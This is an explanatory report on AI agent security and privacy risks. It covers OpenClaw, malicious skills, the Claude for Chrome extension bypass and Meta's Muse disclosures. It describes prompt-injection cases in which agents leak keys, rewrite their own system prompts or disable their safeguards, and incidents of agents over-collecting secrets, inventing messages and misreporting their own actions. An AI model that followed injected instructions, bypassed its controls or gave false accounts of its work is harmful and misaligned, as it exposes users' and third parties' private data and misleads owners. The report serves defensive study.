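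This protects only against data leaving in the web address. OpenAI does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An agent that has loaded a well-known page could still follow an instruction on it to send an email.

Even for addresses, the protection has gaps. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the original problem to OpenAI in early 2023. In his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible. He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know to use it. OpenAI left an earlier version of the check out of its macOS and iOS apps.

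Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, a researcher named Ayush Paul exploited the tool's ability to follow those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that ability.

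Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, lets users block more of the routes by which private data can leave. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, limits images and turns off agent mode. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Some company accounts can keep using connected apps in this mode, and OpenAI advises their administrators to enable an action only if they are confident that an attacker couldn't see its result.

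Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules rather than on a model that an attacker might manipulate. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. But Lockdown Mode disables agent mode, so it is little help to someone who wants an agent to run errands. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex.

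### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule, and widens it to cover damage as well as theft. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Meta argues that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not operate autonomously. It needs a person to approve its actions or some other reliable check on them.

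Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require a person to approve any message to an untrusted recipient. Each choice limits the assistant. If it ignores mail from unknown senders, it will miss a quote from a new plumber, and without private data it is useful mainly for testing.

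Meta recommends that a travel assistant ask before it books anything and be blocked from visiting web addresses it composed itself. A web research agent could browse freely in a browser with no logged-in accounts. An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it could research on the open web first, then lose the ability to send data out before it opens private files.

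The rule is meant to apply only until models can reliably resist injection, and some people at Anthropic think that point is close. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode that screens actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models, but those attempts used only 72 scenarios. Even if the 72 were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 4%, at 95% confidence. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that such screening could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as routine.

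Willison had raised a different objection when Meta published the rule. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe", but Willison pointed out that this combination can do harm without access to private data. For example, a hostile web page could get an agent to delete the user's family photographs even if the agent can't open any files.

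Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, whether or not its contents are private. An agent without that property can make only changes that don't matter to its user, such as those inside a tight sandbox. By this reading, the photo folder is a sensitive system, so the deleting agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

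The reply answers the objection, and the new label is more accurate. Meta intends the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection and says it isn't enough to protect against other dangers, including an agent's own mistakes. A mail summariser that can't send data out complies with the rule but can still tell its owner that a false invoice is genuine. Supervision can also fail if the user approves whatever appears on the screen. And a new session is fresh only if it doesn't load memory where an earlier session saved an attacker's note.

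Under Ayzenberg's reading, applying the rule also requires deciding which systems matter. A software company can give an agent a test environment where nothing of value can break, but on a family laptop almost every folder and logged-in account matters to somebody. An agent with full access to that laptop therefore starts with two of the three properties, and it gains the third as soon as it opens an email from a stranger.

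## Why does running on a personal computer expose more?

An agent on a personal computer runs with the owner's permissions, which cover far more than is necessary for any single task. An agent that files an invoice can usually also open the owner's tax returns, family photos and the files where other programs store their keys, so an attacker who controls the agent doesn't have to break into any of these.

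### Real authority, used for the wrong person

A program on a personal computer mostly gets the permissions of the user who started it. If Anna starts a word processor, it can open nearly every file she can. This has worked tolerably well because a word processor does what its code specifies, and its makers had no reason to make it search her folders for bank statements. An agent has the same permissions, but the text in its context determines how it uses them, and strangers can write some of that text.

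A program in this position is called a confused deputy, a term David C adapted for language models. SC Media traces the idea to Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, with permission to write to the directory that held the system's billing records. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) recounts that a user who couldn't write to the billing file asked the compiler to do it, and the compiler did, because it had permission and nothing checked whose request it was carrying out.

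Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes how Matvey Kukuy, the chief executive of Archestra.AI, sent an email containing an injected instruction to an inbox connected to OpenClaw, then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer it was running on. It had access to both the mailbox and the key, so access checks didn't stop it. A mail summariser with access only to the mailbox might have followed the same instruction, but it couldn't have read the key.

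### An inventory of one laptop

Suppose Anna is a self-employed translator who also maintains a small website. Her children use her laptop in the evenings, under her account. She installs an agent that can run commands, and she runs it without a sandbox.

Some of what the agent can reach is easy to overlook. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) lists places where an intruder can collect credentials in bulk, including SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other computers), the history of typed commands, and the stored logins for Git, a tool programmers use to share code. Anna has all of these because of her website.

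| On the laptop | Whose information it is | What stands between it and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and downloads | Anna's, her family's and her clients' | On a Mac, a permission request for the main folders |
| Stored mail and messages | Anna's and that of everyone who writes to her | On a Mac, Full Disk Access |
| Photographs | Her children's, relatives' and friends' | On a Mac, a permission request for the photo library |
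| Everyday browser | Anna's, plus whatever her bank, doctor and clients show her online | Nothing for accounts already logged in, if the agent controls this browser |
| Saved passwords | Anna's, and her family's if they share accounts | Encryption, until Anna or a program unlocks them |
| SSH keys, Git logins and command history | Anna's and her website customers' | Often nothing, because her own programs need to read them |
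| Folders synchronised with other people | Her clients' and her choir's | The same as for her own documents |
| The agent's settings and records | Anna's and that of anyone the agent has dealt with | File permissions that admit the agent |

Refusing a permission in the last column can protect less data than it seems to. If Anna refuses Full Disk Access, the agent can't open the Mac's stored mail, but it can still read the same messages through webmail in her browser.

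Much of this information belongs to people who never installed an agent. A conversation with a friend contains the friend's words as well as Anna's, and a parents' group may contain the phone numbers of thirty families. Anna can choose to risk her own tax return, but the other parents don't know that she is also risking their information. The damage is also harder to undo than the theft of an access key, which Anna can replace in a few minutes, because she can't take back five years of messages.

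### The agent adds secrets of its own

Installing an agent also creates new files worth stealing. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in the agent's folder may contain secrets or private data. The folder can include access tokens, a WhatsApp login, and transcripts containing private messages, file contents and command output. The agent's sandbox workspaces can also accumulate copies of files the agent has read or written there.

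OpenClaw removes recognisable secrets from its logs and transcripts, and owners can't switch this off. It also recommends file permissions that give access only to the owner's account, and advises owners to "treat disk access as the trust boundary". This is sound advice for guarding against other people who use the same computer, but it does much less against a misled agent or a malicious program running under the owner's account, because both already have that account's access to the disk.

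In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, shows how little effort it can take to find a secret with an agent. He asked his own OpenClaw agent for its configuration file, which mentioned Anthropic but didn't contain his access key for Anthropic's models. He then asked for the key, and the agent searched configuration files, environment variables (settings that the system passes to programs) and other likely places until it found the key. As the owner, he was entitled to ask, but an attacker who can steer the agent can make the same request.

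The agent's instructions and safety settings are on that disk too. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, investigated four OpenClaw cases in early 2026. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a hostile web page could get the agent to run a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts. From then on, an attacker could send the agent new commands from a remote server. MITRE also found that hostile content could get the agent to disable its security features. Requiring approval for every command therefore offers limited protection if the agent can edit the file that stores this setting.

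### Accounts that used to be separate

Without an agent, a stranger who sends Anna a Telegram message can't affect her email. The two services have different logins, and the only connection between them is Anna. An agent connected to both can read an instruction in one, look for data in the other and send that data through either.

Connecting more accounts to an agent quickly increases the number of routes an attack can take. If an agent connects *n* accounts, and each one receives messages from strangers, holds private data and can send messages, an attack can enter through any account, take data from any account and send it out through any account, which gives *n*³ routes. Five connected accounts have 125 routes, compared with five if the accounts are kept separate. Real accounts don't all have all three properties, so 125 is an upper limit, but one more connection can still add more risk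 than the new account carries by itself, because an attack can combine it with the others.

OpenClaw does little by default to keep accounts apart. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can send messages across conversations and chat services unless the owner restricts it. OpenClaw's documentation also warns against signing a company's agent in to personal Apple or Google accounts, or to a personal password manager. On a laptop used for both work and home, work and personal accounts may never have been separated. Cruz writes that an attacker who controls OpenClaw compromises every service it can access.

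### Taking orders while nobody is watching

A personal agent is most useful when it works while its owner is asleep or out, but then nobody sees a strange tool call in time to stop it. One Reddit user reported that an agent kept repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. No attacker was involved and the user lost only money, but an agent copying files to a stranger could have run just as long.

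The owner also needs a way to send the agent instructions remotely, and other people may be able to use it. OpenClaw answers most unknown senders with a pairing code instead of processing their messages. But in a shared Slack workspace where everyone can message the agent, any permitted colleague can prompt it to use its tools, including on files and accounts that the colleague couldn't open directly. OpenClaw's *Security* guidance still assumes, as it did in early 2026, that each gateway (the program that receives messages and runs the agent) has one trusted operator. OpenClaw doesn't offer protection between hostile users of the same gateway.

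OpenClaw also has a control panel, a web page where the owner changes settings and talks to the agent. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that by default only the computer running the agent can open this page. Many owners wanted to open it from their phones. Cruz found that the easiest solution, which online influencers often recommended, was to rent a server and put the panel on the public internet.

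Several companies then scanned the internet for these panels. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the highest of the early counts. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, a blog post by CyberDesserts (2026), gives a later count from Censys data.

| Count by | When, in 2026 | Instances | What the number covers |
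|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Panels with either of the project's two earlier names in the page title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances across daily scans of the default port |
| SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of its scanning | Over 40,000 | Exposed instances, 35.4% of them flagged as vulnerable |
| CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that responded that day |

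These figures don't form a trend, because each scan counted something different. CyberDesserts reports the largest of the four figures and describes it as sharply down from a peak in February.

They are also weaker evidence about laptops than the headlines suggested. Censys found that at least 30% of the instances were on Alibaba's cloud service, and Cruz found that rented servers were the most common arrangement. A stranger can't always get in through a visible panel, because most of those Censys saw still required a token, although Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one.

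The number with no protection was much smaller. Kaspersky reports that one researcher found nearly a thousand. Some owners had put a forwarding program in front of the panel, which made every visitor look like a local user, and OpenClaw let local users in without a password. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, was able to get access keys, Slack accounts and months of chat history, and run commands with full administrator rights.

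Another of MITRE's cases matters more for people who run the agent at home, because keeping the panel private didn't prevent the attack. A single click on a hostile link could give an attacker control of the agent within milliseconds. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the panel could be made to send its stored token to an address the attacker chose. The connection started from the owner's browser, so it got around the rule that only the local computer could reach the agent. The attacker could then turn off the safety controls and run commands. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the researchers published their findings.

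### Warnings and repairs

China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned about OpenClaw on 10 March (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), CNCERT named four dangers: injected instructions that leak system keys, accidental deletion of important data, malicious plugins and known software flaws. It blamed high system privileges combined with weak default settings. On 22 March it issued joint guidelines that included advice for individual users.

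CNCERT was only partly right about the defaults. In January, the panel was local by default, and owners had to change a setting to expose it. But early versions let owners run the panel without authentication, an option OpenClaw removed when it took its present name. OpenClaw now calls its defaults conservative but documents some exceptions. Container images, a packaged form of the program, accept outside connections unless the owner changes this, and a few workspace chat services, such as ClickClack, trust anyone in the workspace.

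The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises individuals to avoid installing the open-source version of OpenClaw on devices that contain sensitive data (*Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, 2026). For most people, that includes their main computer.

Prompt injection accounts for only some of the security problems that users and developers have reported. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security and classified 521 weaknesses reported in them. Failures of access control made up 35.3%, exposure of sensitive data 18.4% and injection of all kinds 16.7%. The injection category also includes ordinary failures to check input, so the share for prompt injection is lower. Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit the reported weaknesses, but the reports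 suggest that most would remain even if the model perfectly resisted injected text. Developers had closed 137 of the 180 GitHub issues by the time the researchers collected them.

### Add-ons that the agent obeys

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are instruction files for particular jobs, sometimes with code attached. Owners share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. An attacker who puts instructions in a web page has to trick the agent into following them, but an owner who adds a skill has already asked the agent to follow its instructions. MITRE notes that skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory.

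In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Koi had checked 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 listed another program as a requirement and used this pretext to install Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. This campaign became known as ClawHavoc.

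Other counts followed as the registry grew. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a wider scan by Bitdefender that found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 (about 8%). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a total of 1,184 by 5 February, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. A few publishers can therefore make a large share of a registry malicious. These counts don't measure how many computers the skills infected.

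The data they took resembles the laptop inventory. Kaspersky lists files, browser passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and data from the Mac's Keychain, where the system stores passwords. In many cases the attack relied on people as well as agents, because victims followed an installation guide and ran the malicious program themselves.

ClawHub responded by adding automated scans, including VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry between February and May and still found five malicious skills. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and another hid its malicious content in a file too large for some scanners to process. The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One was presented as a financial adviser but contained instructions for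 the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher, who could change the recommendations at any time. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator.

OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts, and ClawHub announced further screening with NVIDIA on 1 June. But screening skills is hard because the same abilities can serve good and bad purposes. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June. Of those their program could read, 85% contained signs of privileged actions such as running commands or using the network. Most of these are presumably legitimate, since few skills would be useful without such actions. Other users had offered little guidance, as 78% of all the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

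Of the 61,990 skills that all three of ClawHub's scanners assessed, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. To check the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

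Those rates are for 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so they may not apply to the whole registry. The reviewers were also looking for anything that warranted human review, a much lower standard than malice. Even so, a clean result from one of these scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe to install on a computer full of private files.

### Other programs can use the agent too

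A program on the computer may be able to give the agent instructions without going through the owner. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, a small program that adds features to the browser. It can read and operate pages in the user's logged-in accounts. Chrome gives each extension its own permissions, so an extension that can change pages only on claude.ai does not have permission to read the user's Gmail.

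In April 2026 the security company LayerX found a way around this division. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts added by other extensions. An extension with no special permissions could therefore make Claude act in Gmail or Google Drive. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks.

Another company, Manifold Security, then found that other extensions could still start those tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), three of them involve the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document with its comments. Claude for Chrome starts a task when the user clicks a button on claude.ai, but it didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked. The Hacker News examined version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that the check was still missing.

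The attack works only if the victim already has a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, and the attacker can't change the wording of the tasks. In the default mode, the user still has to approve the action, but if they have turned on "Act without asking", it runs immediately. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one task as finding promotional emails in Gmail and clicking their unsubscribe links. A user wouldn't want an attacker to start this task, but it doesn't by itself send the emails to the attacker.

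Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off permission checks. Only the extension could create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit the setting.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the false clicks under LayerX's earlier report, which would stay open until it had a complete fix. It treated the address setting as information rather than a vulnerability, because only the extension used it, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. By 14 July, Anthropic had not released a fix for the false clicks or responded publicly to Manifold's findings.

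Anthropic's reasoning about the address setting is defensible, though it depends on nobody finding the additional flaw. The false clicks are a clearer failure, and a better model wouldn't have prevented them. Manifold got the same results with three different Claude models. The task used Anthropic's own wording, so the models had no suspicious text to reject.

### What a local model changes

People often choose an agent like OpenClaw to keep their data on their own computers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) argues that running the agent oneself can ease concerns about how a provider handles data, but brings new risks from concentrated privileges, stored records, combined contexts and plugins. An owner who uses a remote model takes on those risks and still shares what the agent reads with the company that runs the model.

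If the model runs on the same computer, that company receives no text that it could keep, lose in a breach or have to hand over to a court. This helps most with files that have never left the laptop, such as a diary or a scanned medical letter. It helps less with Gmail messages, because Google already has them, but no second company gets a copy.

A local model can also work without an internet connection, so the owner can block the network entirely. An agent with a remote model always needs access to the model's provider, and PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used that access to upload files to an attacker's account. If an agent with a local model reads a hostile document, it may still damage files or give a false answer, but it can't send anything to the attacker while the network is blocked.

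Most of the other risks in this section remain when the model runs locally. A local model can still be a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its access on an attacker's behalf, and the keys, transcripts and settings are still on the disk. A malicious skill can steal passwords without using a model at all.

The local model may also be easier to mislead, partly because some of the software that runs such models can treat fake role labels as real. In early 2026 Kaspersky advised OpenClaw users to choose Claude Opus 4.5, a remote model, because it was then the best at spotting prompt injections. Owners who followed that advice were better protected against prompt injections in strangers' emails, but they had to send their own emails to Anthropic.

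The tasks people want a personal agent for tend to need the internet. Anna could safely have an offline agent sort her scanned receipts, but she would have to reconnect it before it could fetch new mail or text her brother. Any private data it had already read could then leak over that connection.

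## Can an agent expose private data when nobody attacks it?

An agent can expose private data during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. If a user asks for one invoice, the agent may open a whole folder of them (over-collection). It may then pass a detail from that folder to someone who shouldn't have it. If the model is remote, its provider also receives everything the agent puts into its context, and may store it, have employees review it or train later models on it.

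These problems need different remedies. Narrower permissions limit what the agent collects, but they don't stop it from sending a permitted detail to the wrong person. A local model only keeps the text away from a provider. Removing untrusted content breaks up the lethal trifecta but doesn't help much here, because an agent that takes input only from its owner can still make mistakes.

### When a true and permitted disclosure is still wrong

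YouTuber Matt Robb was using Meta's agent, Muse, while selling things on Facebook Marketplace. According to 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese news report, Muse mistakenly disclosed his home address, and a buyer turned up while he was out. Robb said that a permission he had given Muse led to the problem. Meta was investigating.

Robb's home address is hardly secret, since his neighbours and anyone who delivers his parcels know it. What went wrong is easier to explain with an account of privacy that doesn't depend on secrecy, such as contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. In her account, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A description of the flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms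 on which it is shared.

In Robb's case, the agent sent Robb's home address to a buyer. That is normal for a Marketplace sale, since a buyer who collects a table has to know where to go. The problem was the terms on which the address was shared, because a seller normally gives it out after agreeing on a time, and this buyer apparently had it without an appointment that Robb knew about.

A permission setting can't easily express this. It can let an agent use the address or forbid it, but "after we have agreed on a time" depends on what has happened in the conversation. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in agents, counts such cases as privacy violations even though the data is accurate and the agent was allowed to have it. The survey's category for these cases covers data that goes to the wrong recipient, serves the wrong purpose or moves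 against the wishes of the person concerned.

Contextual integrity doesn't specify which norms an agent should follow. People seldom write these norms down, and they vary between families and even more between professions. When a user's brother asked which iPad the user had bought for their father, OpenClaw looked it up. The brother needed only the model name. Forwarding the receipt would also have answered him, but it would probably have shown him the price, which some families would mind.

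### The dispute over Jason Aten's messages

In the best-known complaint about Muse, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported in September 2026 that it had read private messages on his Mac. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, quotes him as saying he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" and later found Messages enabled in Muse's settings. Aten also said that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read the messages. When he asked Muse for an explanation, it replied that it had been syncing his device notifications. He concluded that it was collecting the text of the banners that appear on a Mac's screen.

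Meta denied it. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied to Aten first. According to 凤凰网, he said that a user has to grant Full Disk Access in the Mac's own settings, after which Muse restarts, and that the options for how much access Muse gets to Messages are greyed out while Full Disk Access is off. He also said that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around the Mac's protection, and that Muse's answer about notifications was simply wrong. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, then said publicly that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector.

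Two independent developers tested whether a Mac app can read Messages conversations without the user's permission. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. The app tried to open the database where Messages keeps its conversations, and macOS refused. He then tried to have his app control a second program that did have Full Disk Access, and macOS displayed a request for approval that he thinks Aten would have noticed. The other developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded Muse's first run on a Mac in a virtual machine. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes Johnson's finding that an app can open the settings page for Full Disk Access but can't turn the permission on. Johnson concluded that Aten must have granted it at some point.

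Johnson is probably right about that. If he is wrong, macOS has a serious flaw that neither developer could find. Tsai is more charitable to Aten, suggesting that Muse prompted him to enable Full Disk Access and he either forgot or didn't understand what he was agreeing to. That is easy to believe if, as Tsai thinks, most users don't understand the setting's wording.

But the tests support only half of Stone's answer. Apple's system enforces Full Disk Access, while the Messages connector is a switch inside Meta's own app, and neither developer's result explains why the connector was on after Aten had declined it. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access for another purpose, such as searching his files, and a fault or a confusing screen in Muse might then have connected Messages as well. If so, he was mistaken about the permission but did refuse the connector. This is a guess, and Meta's records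 would be more reliable evidence than anyone's memory.

The timing is also unclear. Heer reads Aten's follow-up article as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and later off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer says this might indicate a security problem in macOS, but he also finds Aten's sequence of events confusing. A more mundane possibility is that Muse was using messages it had already copied. Turning a permission off stops new reading but doesn't by itself delete those copies, and Muse keeps its user's data on a virtual machine that Meta runs.

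### What Meta's own employees reported

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation, published on 18 November, based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees who had been using Muse. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added, unprompted, the balances of two bank accounts. Muse offered to message the seller of a coffee table for another employee, who said this was "not my conversation". It reminded a third to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she was sure she had never given Muse access to other apps.

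The first two posts look like one user's data reaching another user, which would be the worst failure described in this section. Reuters could not establish whether the data was real. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts cause Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it appeared to be inventing messages in response. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, calls the messages confirmed hallucinations, meaning that the model made them up. Since the explanation comes from Meta, "probable" would be safer than "confirmed". A person who receives an invented bank balance can't tell that it is invented, even though it discloses no one's data.

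Invention doesn't explain the Signal reminder, because Reuters reproduced that kind of access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. The tests gave a different result on each device:

| Device | How Muse got the text of Signal messages |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Its permission to read notifications |
| Mac | Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | The same requests failed |

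Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that Muse read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. Signal has to decrypt a message to display it, so a program that can read the notification or the screen can read the message. Accessibility tools let software read the screen and work the controls for people who can't see the screen or use a mouse, which makes these tools nearly ideal for an agent too. The iPhone result fits Gruber's *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (2026), which says that Muse can't read a user's encrypted messages on Apple's phones even if the user agrees to everything it asks for.

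One Meta employee found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default, but a Meta spokesperson told reporters that Android users must opt in to notification access. The spokesperson said that Mac users must approve accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this in the system settings. The spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse than the public does, which might explain the difference. If so, the posts are weaker evidence about the public version.

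The Mac test also changes the September dispute a little. Reece and Johnson showed that Muse can't open the Messages database without Full Disk Access. That doesn't rule out Muse learning a message's contents, because text on the screen is available by another route with other permissions. Reuters tested Signal, not Apple's Messages, and nothing shows that Muse read Aten's conversations this way. Still, Stone's statement was broader than the evidence for it. Apple has since restricted the accessibility route on the Mac, and on 20 November Signal began blocking screenshots by default.

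Permission is only part of the complaint from the employee whose sister messaged her. The sister wrote only to her, through an app they presumably both chose for its privacy. A notification preview shows the message to the phone's owner, the person it was meant for. When an agent reads that preview and writes a reminder from it, the message has passed through the systems of a company that neither sister was writing to, regardless of what the settings allowed.

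### A coding assistant that read whole files

An agent can collect more data than it needs even when its task doesn't involve anyone's messages. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed passwords for live systems and access tokens for personnel systems. The article's tags name the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so the case probably comes from a vendor with a commercial interest in such stories. The account is still believable because the mechanism is ordinary, but one case doesn't show how common the problem is.

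An agent can expose private data without being attacked because its tools may return more than it needs. For example, an agent may need one setting from a configuration file, such as the address of a test server, but the obvious command for reading the file returns all forty settings. If three of them are passwords, those passwords enter the agent's context and go to the model's provider, and they may also be saved in a transcript on the disk. Passwords that used to exist in one place then exist in several, even though the agent had no harmful goal and sent no messages.

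A person who opened the same file would also see the passwords, but would probably not copy them anywhere. A tool that returned only the requested setting would avoid the problem. So would keeping passwords out of configuration files, as security engineers have recommended for years. Once passwords have been in an agent's context, it is sensible to replace them, because it is hard to know where all the copies are.

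The repetition is more worrying. The article's summary attributes it to agents that lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. If a user types a warning into one session, the next session starts without it unless the program saves it. To make the warning last, someone has to turn it into a standing instruction or, better, a limit on what the tool can read.

According to the headline, the assistant admitted the leak, but its admission is weak evidence, much weaker than a log of the tool calls. A model generates an account of its own actions the same way it generates any other text, so the account can be wrong about what the program did. Singleton and Reece both think Muse's explanation to Aten was wrong in this way, and it misled him about where to look.

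### How often do agents disclose more than they need to?

AgentDAM, a benchmark published in 2025 by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, was an early attempt to measure how often agents expose private data when nobody attacks them. It gave agents errands on simulated websites, along with private information that was only partly relevant, and counted the runs in which an agent used information it didn't need. Agents built on the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models of the time often did. Instructing the models to consider privacy reduced the problem. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is useful mainly because it shows that an agent can fail this way without an attack.

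Newer tests cover more than the final message. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that a chatbot's maker could protect privacy at a single point, by filtering the answer, but that agents have no such point. Private data can also escape through an agent's searches, tool-call arguments, memory entries and messages to other agents. In one benchmark in their survey, which tests groups of cooperating agents, counting these internal channels raised total exposure well above what the final output showed. In another, agents shared a task that required private information, and leading agents leaked a large fraction of it while cooperating legitimately. In benchmarks based on contextual integrity, agents also frequently share data that is accurate and available but inappropriate to share in the circumstances.

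The survey also describes compositional leakage, in which several harmless disclosures add up to a harmful one. Suppose Anna, the translator, has an agent that tells one client she is unavailable every Thursday, tells a second she will be near the city hospital that day, and asks a third to delay a payment until her insurer has replied. No single message reveals much, but two clients who compared their messages could make a good guess about her health. A check applied to each message separately would approve all three.

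Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the protections they reviewed, only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and what someone can infer across several sessions. It labels each piece of data and restricts where data with that label may go. They also conclude that no existing benchmark tests an agent under one privacy policy across all the places where it handles data, from files to memory to tools. Much of the work in this field exists only as preprints, papers released before formal publication, and they treat those results as provisional in their survey.

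So there is no trustworthy figure for how often a personal agent, used at home on real mail and files, discloses something it shouldn't. The test by Dong and colleagues, in which half the sessions leaked, doesn't provide one, because most of those sessions included a memo that stood in for an attacker's text. What can be said is that a rate would have to be very low to be comfortable. If an agent makes a needless disclosure in a share *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is

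1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of disclosing private data on each task and does ten tasks a day, the chance of at least one disclosure within a month is about 95%. The 1% is invented for illustration, and many such disclosures would be trivial, like the price of an iPad. Even so, an owner who uses the agent every day would not experience the problem as solved, although a benchmark score of 99% would make it sound that way.

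Trying to lower the rate also has a drawback, because an agent's answers become less useful as it withholds more, as Lahjouji and Colaco note. For example, an agent can't sell a table for its owner if it never gives out the owner's address.

### What the providers keep

When a remote model's provider receives private text, how much this matters depends on what the provider does with it. The provider has to process the text to produce a reply, but storing it afterwards, having people read it and training on it are separate choices, and providers have different settings for them.

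Google ties several of these to one setting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warns that Google's assistant Gemini stores a user's activity by default (EFF). According to Gizmodo, people may review some of that data. A Google spokesperson told the site that when a user turns the activity setting off, nobody reviews their Gemini chats and Google doesn't use them to improve its models. The spokesperson also said that Gemini can still send messages and make calls with the setting off, and that users disconnect it from their apps separately. Turning the setting off therefore limits what Google keeps, but doesn't limit what Gemini can access.

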